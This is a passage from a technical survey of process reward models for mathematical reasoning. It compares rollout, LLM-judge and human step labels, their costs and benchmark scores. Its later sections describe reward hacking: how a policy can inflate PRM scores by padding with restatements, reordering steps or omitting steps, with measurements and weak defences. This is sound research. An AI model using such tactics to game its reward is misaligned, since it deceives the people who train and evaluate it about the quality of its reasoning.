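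max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005

The first condition selects steps where the average score is inconclusive, and the second selects steps where the classifiers disagree. The PRM trains only on the solutions that go to the judge, QwQ-32B. Running the PRM on the rest takes little compute, because it only reads them.

In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3 with half of the labels, the same score as training on all of them. Training on an equal number of randomly chosen solutions scored 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues chose the thresholds using ProcessBench results, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, but most of the other thresholds they tried also beat random selection. They then applied the filter to 1.06 million new solutions and sent 563,030 of them to the judge, which reduced the number to be labeled by 47%. The final PRM scored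 75.0 on ProcessBench.

They also claim that this PRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with 6% as many tokens generated for labelling. Most of that saving comes from doing without rollouts. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions for the Qwen model with both rollouts and a judge, which took about 20.7 billion generated tokens by Duan and colleagues' formulas. A judge alone would have needed 1.65 billion, or 8%. Token counts understate the judge's computation relative to rollouts, because a token from a 32-billion-parameter judge takes over four times as much computation as one from a 7-billion-parameter completer.

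The two selection rules find different mistakes. If a PRM confidently accepts a wrong step, ActPRM may skip the solution because it selects for uncertainty, whereas Lightman and colleagues' rule targets such mistakes when the final answer is wrong. Neither rule helps much when labels are already very cheap. Generating a 600-token candidate with V4.1 Flash costs about 0.04 cents, so keeping one candidate in five costs about 0.2 cents per solution kept, which is more than a critique from the same model would cost.

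### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

A PRM that trains only on steps up to the first error doesn't need rollouts from every step. In OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues find the first error with a binary search. They run k rollouts from the middle of a solution whose final answer is wrong. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, they search the second half, and if all fail, they search the first half. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains.

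Suppose the first error in the ten-step solution is at step 7. The search would go like this:

- After step 5, some rollouts succeed, so the error is in steps 6 to 10.
- After step 8, all fail, so it is in steps 6 to 8.
- After step 7, all fail, so it is in steps 6 and 7.
- After step 6, some succeed, so it is at step 7.

At eight rollouts each, these four probes use 6,720 tokens, compared with 21,600 for rollouts from every step. For a solution with T steps, the search needs about log₂(T) probes, or seven for 100 steps.

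The search is reliable only if rollouts succeed from every point before the first error and never after it. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, but completers often recover from errors. Suppose the first error is at step 2, and after that step and each later one there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds. The probe after step 5 then has a 34% chance of sending the search to the later steps, and it never returns to the earlier ones. Checking the steps in order would put the error at step 6 or later only if the probes after steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 were all misleading, which happens about 1% of the time if the probes are independent.

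False negatives have the opposite effect. If the error is at step 9 and each probe of a valid step has a 10% chance of failing completely, checking in order places the error too early 57% of the time, because it probes all eight valid steps. A binary search probes only two of them, so it places the error too early 19% of the time. Binary search therefore suits problems on which the completer often fails after valid steps but rarely recovers from wrong ones.

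Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points, 75 times as many as the 200,000 that running rollouts from every step produced on the same budget. Binary search over 16 pieces accounts for a factor of about four. The rest probably comes from reusing stored rollouts and from collecting many overlapping examples per problem. Overlapping examples are less informative than the same number of separate ones. The team trained on only 1.5 million of the 15 million data points.

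Varying the number of rollouts also saves compute. A soft label with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 rollouts if the step's value p is 0.5, nine if p is 0.9, and two if p is 0.98. *From Static to Dynamic* accordingly identifies the fixed number of rollouts as a bottleneck. *SCAN* uses a simpler method and runs no rollouts on solutions that reach the right answer to easy problems.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes EpicPRM, which adapts both the number of rollouts and the search to the problem's difficulty. It starts with 16 rollouts from the bare problem and adds more until at least ten succeed, so hard problems get more samples. The first probe comes earlier in the solution on harder problems, because the team found that models make their first error sooner on these. A step passes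 if the success rate after it is more than half the rate from the bare problem.

The team measured the cost of labelling 800 wrong-answer solutions in three ways:

| Search | Steps probed | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, 48 rollouts per probe | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary, 48 rollouts per probe | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary, 16 to 72 rollouts | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

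Changing the starting point reduced the number of probes by only 3%, so nearly all the gain over plain binary search came from using fewer rollouts. The 64% reduction compared with checking in order also depends on using 48 rollouts as the baseline. Even the adaptive search used about 34,000 tokens per solution, more than it would take to sample eight rollouts from every step of the ten-step example, though its extra samples make the ratios more precise.

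EpicPRM also replaces the count of successes with a weighted one, to reduce the effect of chance in small samples. As written, the formula gives more weight to rollouts that the completer considers less likely, which seems to be the opposite of what was intended. The labels were still useful. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, a PRM scored 35.5 on ProcessBench when trained on EpicPRM's 50,000 steps, 26.6 when trained on the much larger *Math-Shepherd* dataset, and 41.1 when trained on PRM800K. Making the EpicPRM dataset took about 260 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or 75 processor-seconds per step.

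### Keeping labels current

These prices are for labelling a dataset once. If a policy trains against the PRM, it stops making some errors and starts making others, and the old solutions contain few examples of the new errors, whether annotators or rollouts supplied the labels. A team can keep its old annotations and add new ones, because an annotation remains true of the step it describes. A rollout label can also become wrong even though the step is unchanged, because a better policy succeeds from steps where the old one failed.

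*Math-Shepherd* contains some evidence of this ageing. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B against their PRM, then used the same PRM to choose among 256 solutions. Before the training, the PRM's choices were more accurate than majority voting by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. Afterwards, they were more accurate by only 1.0 point on GSM8K and less accurate by 1.2 points on MATH. The team attributes this to the original PRM being too weak for the improved policy. The policy had also learned to write what this PRM scores highly, which would make it harder for the PRM to choose among its solutions.

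PRM800K does not show how often labels need refreshing, because Lightman and colleagues updated the PRM that selected solutions but used the same model to write them throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that using the labels to train a PRM for a different policy is enough to cause problems, since PRM800K's solutions came from a GPT-4 model whose errors differ from those of the open models they tested.

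Suppose a team labels 10,000 new ten-step solutions at each of 20 points during training. With V4.1 Flash, a judge would cost about $250 and rollouts about $2,600. Critiques by Fable 5.2 would cost about $16,000. Human annotators would need up to 16,700 hours, and even a team that could pay them would struggle to get the labels before the policy changed again. If the policy completes its own rollouts, they also take up hardware that could be used to train it.

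Judging during training also takes time. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, training steps took 340 to 420 seconds with the judge and 270 to 400 seconds for a method without it, though other jobs were sharing the machines. Some methods avoid separate step labels by updating an implicit reward from final answers during training.

### Training with no step labels

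Copying the final result to every step takes the least compute, because it requires no generated tokens beyond the solution. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels all steps as right if the final answer is right and all as wrong if it isn't. If a ten-step solution makes its first error at step 7 and ends in a wrong answer, the six correct steps before the error are also labelled wrong.

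To limit the damage, the PRM divides its prediction for each step among three options, *right*, *wrong* and *buffer*, whose probabilities add up to 1. The buffer lets the PRM avoid committing itself. The loss for a step labelled right or wrong is:

right: −log(p_right + β p_buffer)

wrong: −log(p_wrong + β p_buffer)

If β were always 1, the PRM could reduce the loss to zero by putting all its probability in the buffer. FreePRM therefore sets β to 1 with probability p_buffer and to 0 otherwise, so a PRM that relies on the buffer is sometimes penalised. Suppose a valid step has the label "wrong", and the PRM gives 0.2 to right, 0.2 to wrong and 0.6 to the buffer. Ordinary cross-entropy would push p_wrong up with a gradient of 1/0.2 = 5. With the buffer, the average gradient is 0.6/0.8 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.75, so the false label has a little over half the effect. The last step has no buffer and carries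 extra weight, because the final answer is good evidence about that step.

FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench after training on the solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* dataset without their step labels. PRMs with the same base model scored 28.9 when trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels. FreePRM used the cheapest labels of the three but scored only 3.5 points below the PRM trained on human labels, which were the most expensive.

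The details make the result harder to interpret. With 20% of the data and without the buffer or extra weight, the crude labels scored 28.5, almost the same as the PRM with rollout labels. Adding the buffer raised the score to 34.3, and tripling the weight of the last step raised it to 49.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from emphasising the final answer, and it isn't obvious why that should help a PRM find the first error. The score also fell from 49.1 with 20% of the data to 41.7 with 40%, then rose to 44.3 with 60%, 46.4 with 80% and 53.0 with all of it, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

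FreePRM also performs worse on hard problems, which the average does not show. It located the first error in only 27.7% of the flawed solutions on Omni-MATH, compared with 63.8% on GSM8K.

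## How the trained models compare

That test compared FreePRM with two other PRMs, one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, which scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K's, which scored 56.5. Both come from the closest thing there is to a controlled comparison of label sources. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on labels from rollouts, a judge and people. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 across seven mathematics benchmarks, where the PRM chose the solution with the highest product of step scores.

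| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge (the same data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On the team's own data and PRM800K, the PRMs that were better at finding errors were worse at choosing answers. None of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which was right 66.2% of the time.

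Only the two PRMs with 860,000 samples were trained on the same data, so replacing rollout labels with judge labels raised F1 by 6.4 points, at least for this judge and these completers. The further 10-point gain with human labels is harder to attribute to the labels, because a GPT-4 model wrote PRM800K's solutions and all its problems come from MATH. Training details also affect the score. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports 60.6 for another PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model, four points higher than Zhang and colleagues' version.

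### Easy and hard problems

The average F1 hides a clear win for rollouts. On GSM8K, the PRM with rollout labels scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. It fell behind on harder problems, as its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions shows:

| Labels | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, flawless | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
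| LLM judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The rollout-based PRM wrongly flagged errors in 59% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, as we would expect if false negative labels had trained it to reject valid steps on hard problems. The PRM trained on judge labels accepted nearly every flawless solution, but it missed three-quarters of the errors or placed them at the wrong step. This is consistent with audits that found judges to be lenient.

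But rollout labels don't always make a PRM too strict. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* accepted 93.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions and located only 7.4% of the errors. *Math-Shepherd* covers only GSM8K and MATH problems, so its PRM was not trained on any labelled olympiad solutions.

### Why best-of-8 reversed the order

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to correct answers reached through flawed steps. Best-of-8 counts these as successes, and the team's manual check had found them to be common on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, for example, they made up 27.4% of the policy's correct answers.

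Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a mistake that is hard to spot. A strict PRM might score them 0.2 and 0.6 and choose the wrong answer. A PRM that misses both mistakes might score them 0.9 and 0.8 and choose the right one. If another candidate reaches the right answer by valid steps, the strict PRM can choose that one instead, so strictness should do the most harm on hard problems, where such candidates are rare.

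To test whether the PRMs differ in this way, the team took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a flawed step. The PRM trained on rollout labels identified the error in 22.2% of them, the one trained on judge labels in 26.2% and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%, the reverse of their order in best-of-8. These percentages are averages that give equal weight to four problem sets, and the GSM8K set has only seven solutions. One of those seven solutions moves the average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole difference between rollout and judge labels, so the advantage of human labels is more secure than that of judge labels over rollout labels.

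The best-of-8 results fit the explanation less well. On OlympiadBench, where tolerating flawed steps should help a lot, the PRM trained on human labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on rollout labels, 44.0% to 43.6%. About two-thirds of the rollout-based PRM's overall lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, where it chose 13 more right answers than the PRM trained on human labels and eight more than the one trained on judge labels. Best-of-N clearly can reward tolerance of bad reasoning, but the rollout-based PRM's lead is too small to show that it did here.

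### The aggregation rule changes the ranking

The order also depends on how the PRMs combine their step scores. Zhang and colleagues repeated best-of-8 with two other rules:

| Labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (860,000 samples) | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LLM judge (the same data) | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

Rollout labels rank last when solutions are scored by their minimum step score. With the last step's score, rollout labels do better than any other combination in the table and slightly better than majority voting. These results support the team's advice to use the last step for rollout labels, which in effect turns the PRM into an ORM, and the product or minimum for other labels.

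The evidence for this advice comes mainly from the team's own PRMs. Using the last step's score worked best for all four PRMs the team trained on rollout labels, but not for three rollout-based PRMs from other groups. For one of these, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, accuracy was 63.1% with the last step's score and 64.9% with the product of the step scores. When the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the choice of rule made almost no difference for the team's *Math-Shepherd* PRM, with accuracy between 69.3% and 69.5%.

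Some PRMs may behave like outcome models even when a response's score is the product or minimum of its step scores. Both depend heavily on the lowest step score, which Zhang and colleagues found often falls on the final step, where the answer is usually stated. This happened in more than 40% of responses for four of the 11 PRMs they tested, and EurusPRM-Stage1 had the highest rate, at 54.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has turned them into models that score answers.

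That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a PRM that tracked whether the solution had contained any error so far would also tend to give its lowest score at the end. The label source doesn't determine the pattern either. Wang and colleagues' original PRM gave its lowest score to the final step in 44.5% of responses, while the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same *Math-Shepherd* dataset did so in only 9.8%.

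Because the product penalises longer chains, it also favours solutions that omit steps, even necessary ones. The geometric mean, which is the Tth root of the product for a solution with T steps, corrects for length. *StrictPRMBench* (Pengfei Zheng, 2026) tested this by deleting one step from a solution and putting the shortened version among the 32 candidates. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this changed the selected solution an average of 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. For the Qwen PRM, the differences were only one or two points and could be due to chance.

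On unedited solutions to 500 MATH problems, the product and the geometric mean were about equally accurate with the Qwen PRM, selecting 372 and 369 right answers. They selected different solutions for 216 problems. In 149 of those cases both solutions had the right answer, so best-of-N accuracy can't be used to compare their reasoning.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources by *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if the rollout and judge labels placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, well above the 40.1 for one trained on all the rollout labels and almost the same as the 46.5 for one trained on all the judge labels.

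Agreement is informative because the two sources tend to make different mistakes. A completer may repair a wrong step or fail after a valid one. A judge reads the step itself, so neither event misleads it, but it may accept an invalid argument that sounds plausible. Suppose each source locates the first error correctly in 60% of solutions, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong locations coincide a quarter of the time. The kept solutions then consist of:

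both right: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

both wrong in the same place: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04

The filter keeps 40% of the data, and 90% of what it keeps is correctly labelled. Mistakes that both sources make at the same step still get through.

The gains were much larger when the team started with 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million:

| Training labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
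| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

Hard labels probably gained more because the filter checks only where the first error is, which selects solutions whose hard labels match the correctness of the steps but leaves the soft labels unchanged. Suppose a valid step on a hard problem leads to the right answer in three of eight rollouts. If the judge also accepts the step, its hard label of 1 is well supported, but its soft label is still 0.375. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore still learns to give low scores to valid steps on hard problems.

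Before filtering, the team also tried stricter definitions of a hard label. F1 stayed at 40.2 when a step needed two successful rollouts instead of one, but fell to 36.6 when it needed more than half and to 29.5 when it needed all eight. Best-of-8 accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 64.4%. For these completers, rejecting more valid steps did more harm than accepting more wrong ones.

It isn't clear how much the rollouts contributed to the score of 66.5. On the smaller dataset, filtering did no better than the judge alone, and the team did not report a PRM trained on judge labels for all 3 million samples. Filtering also doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, since every solution needs both kinds of label before the team can discard it. A good enough judge may make rollouts unnecessary. Duan and colleagues' PRM, which used a stronger judge and no rollouts, scored slightly higher than Zhang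 and colleagues' released 7-billion-parameter PRM.

The filtered PRM behaves as if it had learned correctness, even though rollouts supplied half of the evidence for its labels. In best-of-8, the released 7-billion-parameter model was right 67.6% of the time when responses were ranked by the product of their step scores and 66.1% when they were ranked by the last step's score. It was the first of the team's 7-billion-parameter PRMs to clearly beat majority voting.

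### Better error-finding without better answers

A PRM can be much better than an ORM at finding errors but only about as good at selecting correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their 72-billion-parameter PRM with an ORM of the same size. The PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and the ORM 38.9, but in best-of-8 selection the PRM was right 69.3% of the time and the ORM 68.9%. With 64 candidates per problem, on a partly different set of benchmarks, the ORM did better, with 60.5% to the PRM's 59.2%. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy.

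Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar disconnect with *PRMBench*, a different test of error-finding. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain specific faults, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct. The main score combines F1 for right steps with F1 for wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

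On this scale, people scored 83.8, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 65.5, and the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0. But when Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions by the reasoning model QwQ, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM was right 74.3% of the time and the Qwen PRM 73.4%. Across the seven PRMs, the correlation between PRMBench and best-of-8 results was −0.05. This is weak evidence that finding errors and choosing solutions are unrelated abilities, because there were only seven PRMs and their best-of-8 scores were all within 2.4 points of each other. It does show that best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ widely in how well they find errors.

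In that experiment, all seven PRMs beat majority voting by more than 16 points, but in Zhang and colleagues' main tests, most PRMs did worse than majority voting. Whether a PRM is worth using for best-of-N therefore depends at least as much on the policy and the problems as on the PRM's labels.

PRMBench also shows that many PRMs readily approve wrong steps. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which was trained on rollouts, labelled 95.0% of the right steps correctly but only 13.0% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap between PRMs and people arises because redundant steps can be valid, and a PRM trained on correctness isn't taught to mark them down, especially if its builders count neutral steps as good, as they usually do with PRM800K. The Qwen PRM scored 49.0 on redundant steps, compared with 80.2 for people.

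PRMBench's problems and correct solutions come from PRM800K, including its training set, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have seen them before, which could give it an advantage over PRMs trained on other labels. *GPRM* reports a score of 58.3 for Zhang and colleagues' PRM800K model. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* reports 54.0 for a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* from the same base model, and 61.0 after adding step labels from planning problems, where a program can check each action.

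### How far other methods have caught up

Models trained on human labels no longer get the best ProcessBench scores. Training on Ding and colleagues' denoised rollout labels gave slightly better results than training on PRM800K, and some methods do better still without step labels. Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on solutions from PRM800K, labeled only by whether the final answer was right, and it scored 64.3. *RefCritic* (2025) trains models to write critiques, with rewards that don't depend on step labels. Its two models averaged 68 and 77, and one model's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500 during training.

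These results show that a poor set of step labels can be worse than none. The base models and the amount of computation differ, so the results don't show that step labels are useless. PRMs trained on unfiltered rollout labels have usually scored between 27 and 41. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reports a baseline at the low end, 27.7, and a higher score for its own labels, which are computed from answer probabilities.

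Progress on ProcessBench has also slowed. The 14-billion-parameter version of *GPRM*, from November 2026, scored 75.8, below Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM from January 2025 and far below o1-mini as a prompted judge in 2024. A high score on ProcessBench also doesn't guarantee success on harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a benchmark of leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended problems. People spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions. On the same task of finding the first error, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on this benchmark.

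### Subjects other than mathematics

The advantage of PRMs over ORMs is less clear outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of reward model trained under the same conditions. Two were PRMs and two were ORMs, and one of each type wrote a critique before scoring. On mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the PRM without critiques beat the ORM without critiques, as Lightman and colleagues had found. The two models that wrote critiques did better still, with the ORM slightly ahead of the PRM.

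The team then moved to multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, using step labels that Zeng and colleagues had obtained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Here the PRM without critiques was no better than the ORM without critiques. The critique-writing ORM did best overall and the critique-writing PRM did worst. The pattern was similar with other base models. However, the best option is slow, since writing several critiques per solution took about 114 times as long as producing a score directly.

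This experiment compares noisy step labels with outcome labels, which are exact because a program can check a multiple-choice answer. It doesn't compare judge labels with rollouts, because all the step labels in the 14 fields came from a judge. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly flipping some of PRM800K's step labels. The PRM without critiques quickly got worse, though real labelling mistakes are less random and may have a different effect. They also found little difference between aggregating step scores by the minimum, mean, product or last step, so the strong effect of aggregation that Zhang and colleagues measured may be specific to rollout labels.

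The critique-writing PRM also had too few long solutions in its training data. The team kept a critique only if its verdicts on the steps matched the existing labels, a form of consensus filtering between two language models. Long solutions offer more chances to disagree, so the filter removed many of them. It left 94,156 critiques for the PRM, compared with 171,780 for the ORM, whose critiques had to match only the final outcome. The PRM gained least in fields where its training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions. More accurate labels and a looser filter let more solutions through but didn't correct the imbalance or improve the results. Zhang and colleagues' filter might have a similar bias, but they did not report the lengths.

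### Long solutions and solutions that correct themselves

A PRM has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution. If the logarithm of each step score has an independent error with variance σ², the logarithm of the product over T steps has an error with variance Tσ². Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a PRM's expected squared error grows at least in proportion to T while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. Using the lowest step score instead of the product has a similar problem. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, with independent errors, it will reject at least one step in 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and in 87% of flawless hundred-step solutions.

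As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the 14 fields, the critique-writing PRM's advantage over majority voting shrank as the average number of steps rose, with a correlation of −0.61. For the PRM without critiques, the correlation was only −0.06, so length explains little of how its results varied across fields.

Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs fail on solutions that make a mistake and later recover, which reasoning models often produce. They tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer, and the PRMs did badly. These solutions, about 521 or 15.3% of the benchmark, include some in which the error was never corrected but didn't affect the answer. By their definition, they are also the solutions Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs notice flawed reasoning. Zhang and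 colleagues count it as a success when a PRM rejects such a solution, while Lee and colleagues count it as a failure. The larger PRMs did worse in Lee and colleagues' test, as we would expect if they were better at finding errors.

An ORM therefore has an advantage in choosing answers on these solutions. The better test for checking reasoning would be whether a PRM can distinguish an error that the solution later corrects from one that it doesn't. A standard PRM can't do this because it scores each step before any correction appears. *GPRM* therefore also gives its model the later steps, along with the model's own verdicts on the earlier ones. The model mislocated the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. However, a search algorithm must then finish a solution before it can score a candidate step, which brings back part of the computation that rollouts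 require.

Direct comparisons of label sources on such solutions are scarce. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) developed an annotation method for reasoning in which a model reflects on its own mistakes. They report that the method needed less data and produced better PRMs than rollout labels did. *GPRM* was also trained without rollout labels, first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with deliberately inserted errors, then on difficult examples from PRM800K. Although all this training was on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model found the earliest error in 54.0% of failed agent trajectories on Agent Error Bench, which covers household tasks, online shopping and general assistance. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% when simply prompted, and in 45.0% as part of a specialised debugging system.

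## How a policy raises its score without reasoning better

In nearly all of these comparisons, the models that wrote the solutions had never trained against the PRM that scored them. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to write text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, high-scoring outputs tend to be good. Later, the policy finds outputs that score high without being good, and the score keeps rising while quality falls.

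### What each kind of label leaves open

A step can be labeled correct without advancing the solution. "Let n be the number we are looking for" is correct in almost any solution. Suppose a PRM gives this sentence 0.99 and each step of a genuine ten-step attempt 0.95. The attempt scores 0.60 if the step scores are multiplied and 0.95 if the lowest is used, so under either rule the policy scores higher by writing only that sentence. Restating the problem works for the same reason. Training on PRM800K particularly encourages this, because PRM builders usually count its neutral steps as good.

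Value labels should give no credit for an empty sentence. If the completer solves a problem a fifth of the time, the true value after the sentence is still 0.2. But the PRM has to estimate value from the text. On a problem that is too hard for it, it can only rely on features that correlated with success in its training data, such as a tidy series of equations or a confident conclusion, and a policy can produce those without solving anything.

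Even if step values were exact, a policy could raise its score without reasoning better. A step that states the right answer with no argument has a value of 1, and so does a false step that the completer always corrects. The policy can also write steps that help only the completer. If a weak completer often makes mistakes in long division, writing out the division in full raises the value of the step, even when the policy would have got it right without doing so.

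### How added steps change the total

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an episode. If the reward for each step is its score, a policy can raise its total reward by writing more steps, even ones that score only 0.1. Ten steps that score 0.8 give a total of 8.0, and adding five restatements that score 0.9 raises it to 12.5.

Taking the mean removes this automatic gain. For k original steps with an average score of r and m added steps with an average score of a:

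change in the mean = m/(k + m) × (a − r)

Added steps therefore raise the mean only if they score above the solution's own average. The table shows what five extra steps at 0.9 do under several rules:

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.8 | With five more | Ten steps at 0.95 | With five more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
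| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

When step scores are averaged, padding raises the scores of weak solutions and lowers those of strong ones, which narrows the gap the PRM is supposed to detect. Multiplying the step scores, like giving a reward of log q per step, penalises every added step. This stops padding but encourages the policy to leave steps out, in the extreme leaving one step or none.

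### Altering solutions without altering their correctness

When a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, whether padding raises the score depends on how the PRM scores a restatement. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) measured this along with two other changes. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench, and the team had it insert an error in the middle of half of the solutions. A program then labelled each solution by its final answer. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions.

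They altered the solutions in three ways. They inserted restatements, such as "Let me restate what we have so far" followed by a paraphrase. They reordered steps that don't depend on each other, in some cases moving the step with the highest PRM score to the front or the back. They also added phrases like "clearly" and "by definition". None of these edits should affect whether a solution is right, so a good PRM's scores should hardly change.

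The team checked how far the correlation between score and correctness fell, and how many solutions gained more than 10% in score:

| Model | Correlation before | Drop from restating | Drop from reordering | Inflated by restating | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
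| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Prompted critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

Reordering did the most damage to *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork's PRM, while restatements did the most to the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs. Words of confidence had little effect on any of them. The RLHFlow PRM's scores had so little to do with correctness at the start that they could not get much worse, which makes it look robust.

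Averaging step scores can explain the Qwen result. A restatement of correct work is also correct, so a PRM that detects errors should score it highly, which raises the mean of any solution with a lower average. A solution that averages more than 0.91 can't gain 10%, because the maximum score is 1. The 47.6% must therefore come from solutions that the PRM had rated lower, where an undeserved increase is most harmful.

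With *Math-Shepherd*, by contrast, restatements lowered the average score slightly, by 0.027, but more than a fifth of the solutions still gained over 10%. Neutral filler sentences reduced the correlation by only 0.012, so extra length alone doesn't explain the effect.

Some of the sensitivity comes from the experiment's scoring rule. Shihab and colleagues used the mean step score for every PRM, although the Qwen PRM's builders use the product or the minimum, and restatements can't raise either of those. For a PRM that predicts success, the mean depends on the order of the steps even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose a solution has an easy step and a hard step, in either order, and then the answer. If the chance of success is 0.4 after the easy step alone, 0.9 after the hard step alone, 0.9 after both and 1 after the answer, the mean is 0.77 with the easy step first and 0.93 with the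 hard step first, while the last step's score is 1 in both cases. This may partly explain why reordering affected *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork's PRM most, since both predict success.

Score variation unrelated to correctness can't be the whole explanation for the loss of correlation from reordering, although Shihab and colleagues attribute the loss to it. Their plot for *Math-Shepherd* shows the scores of flawed solutions drifting upwards while those of correct ones mostly stay the same. This is worse than random variation because it favours wrong answers. Some of the unchecked reorderings are also probably invalid, since human annotators checked 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid.

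The critic was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to score a solution 1 if every step was right and 0 otherwise. Before reordering, its scores correlated less with correctness than those of most of the PRMs, but reordering barely changed the correlation. Afterward it was 0.326, compared with 0.229 for *Math-Shepherd*. Some of this stability may come from the scoring format, since a small loss of confidence doesn't change a 0-or-1 answer.

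Shihab and colleagues also tested three simple defences for *Math-Shepherd*. The best used the lower of the PRM's score and the critic's. It detected 19% of the solutions with restatements and 34% of the reordered ones, with false alarms on 5% to 6% of unaltered solutions. A length penalty detected 13% and 22%, respectively. It did better on reordering, which doesn't change the length, so it was probably reacting to the higher scores. The third defence, which looks for scores outside the normal range, detected nothing. As the paper defines it, it flags unusually low scores, so it was unlikely to detect inflated ones.

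The first two defences would do less well in training than even their modest figures suggest. Both compare the altered solution's score with the original's, but a policy in training produces only the altered solution.

### Training a policy on the scores alone

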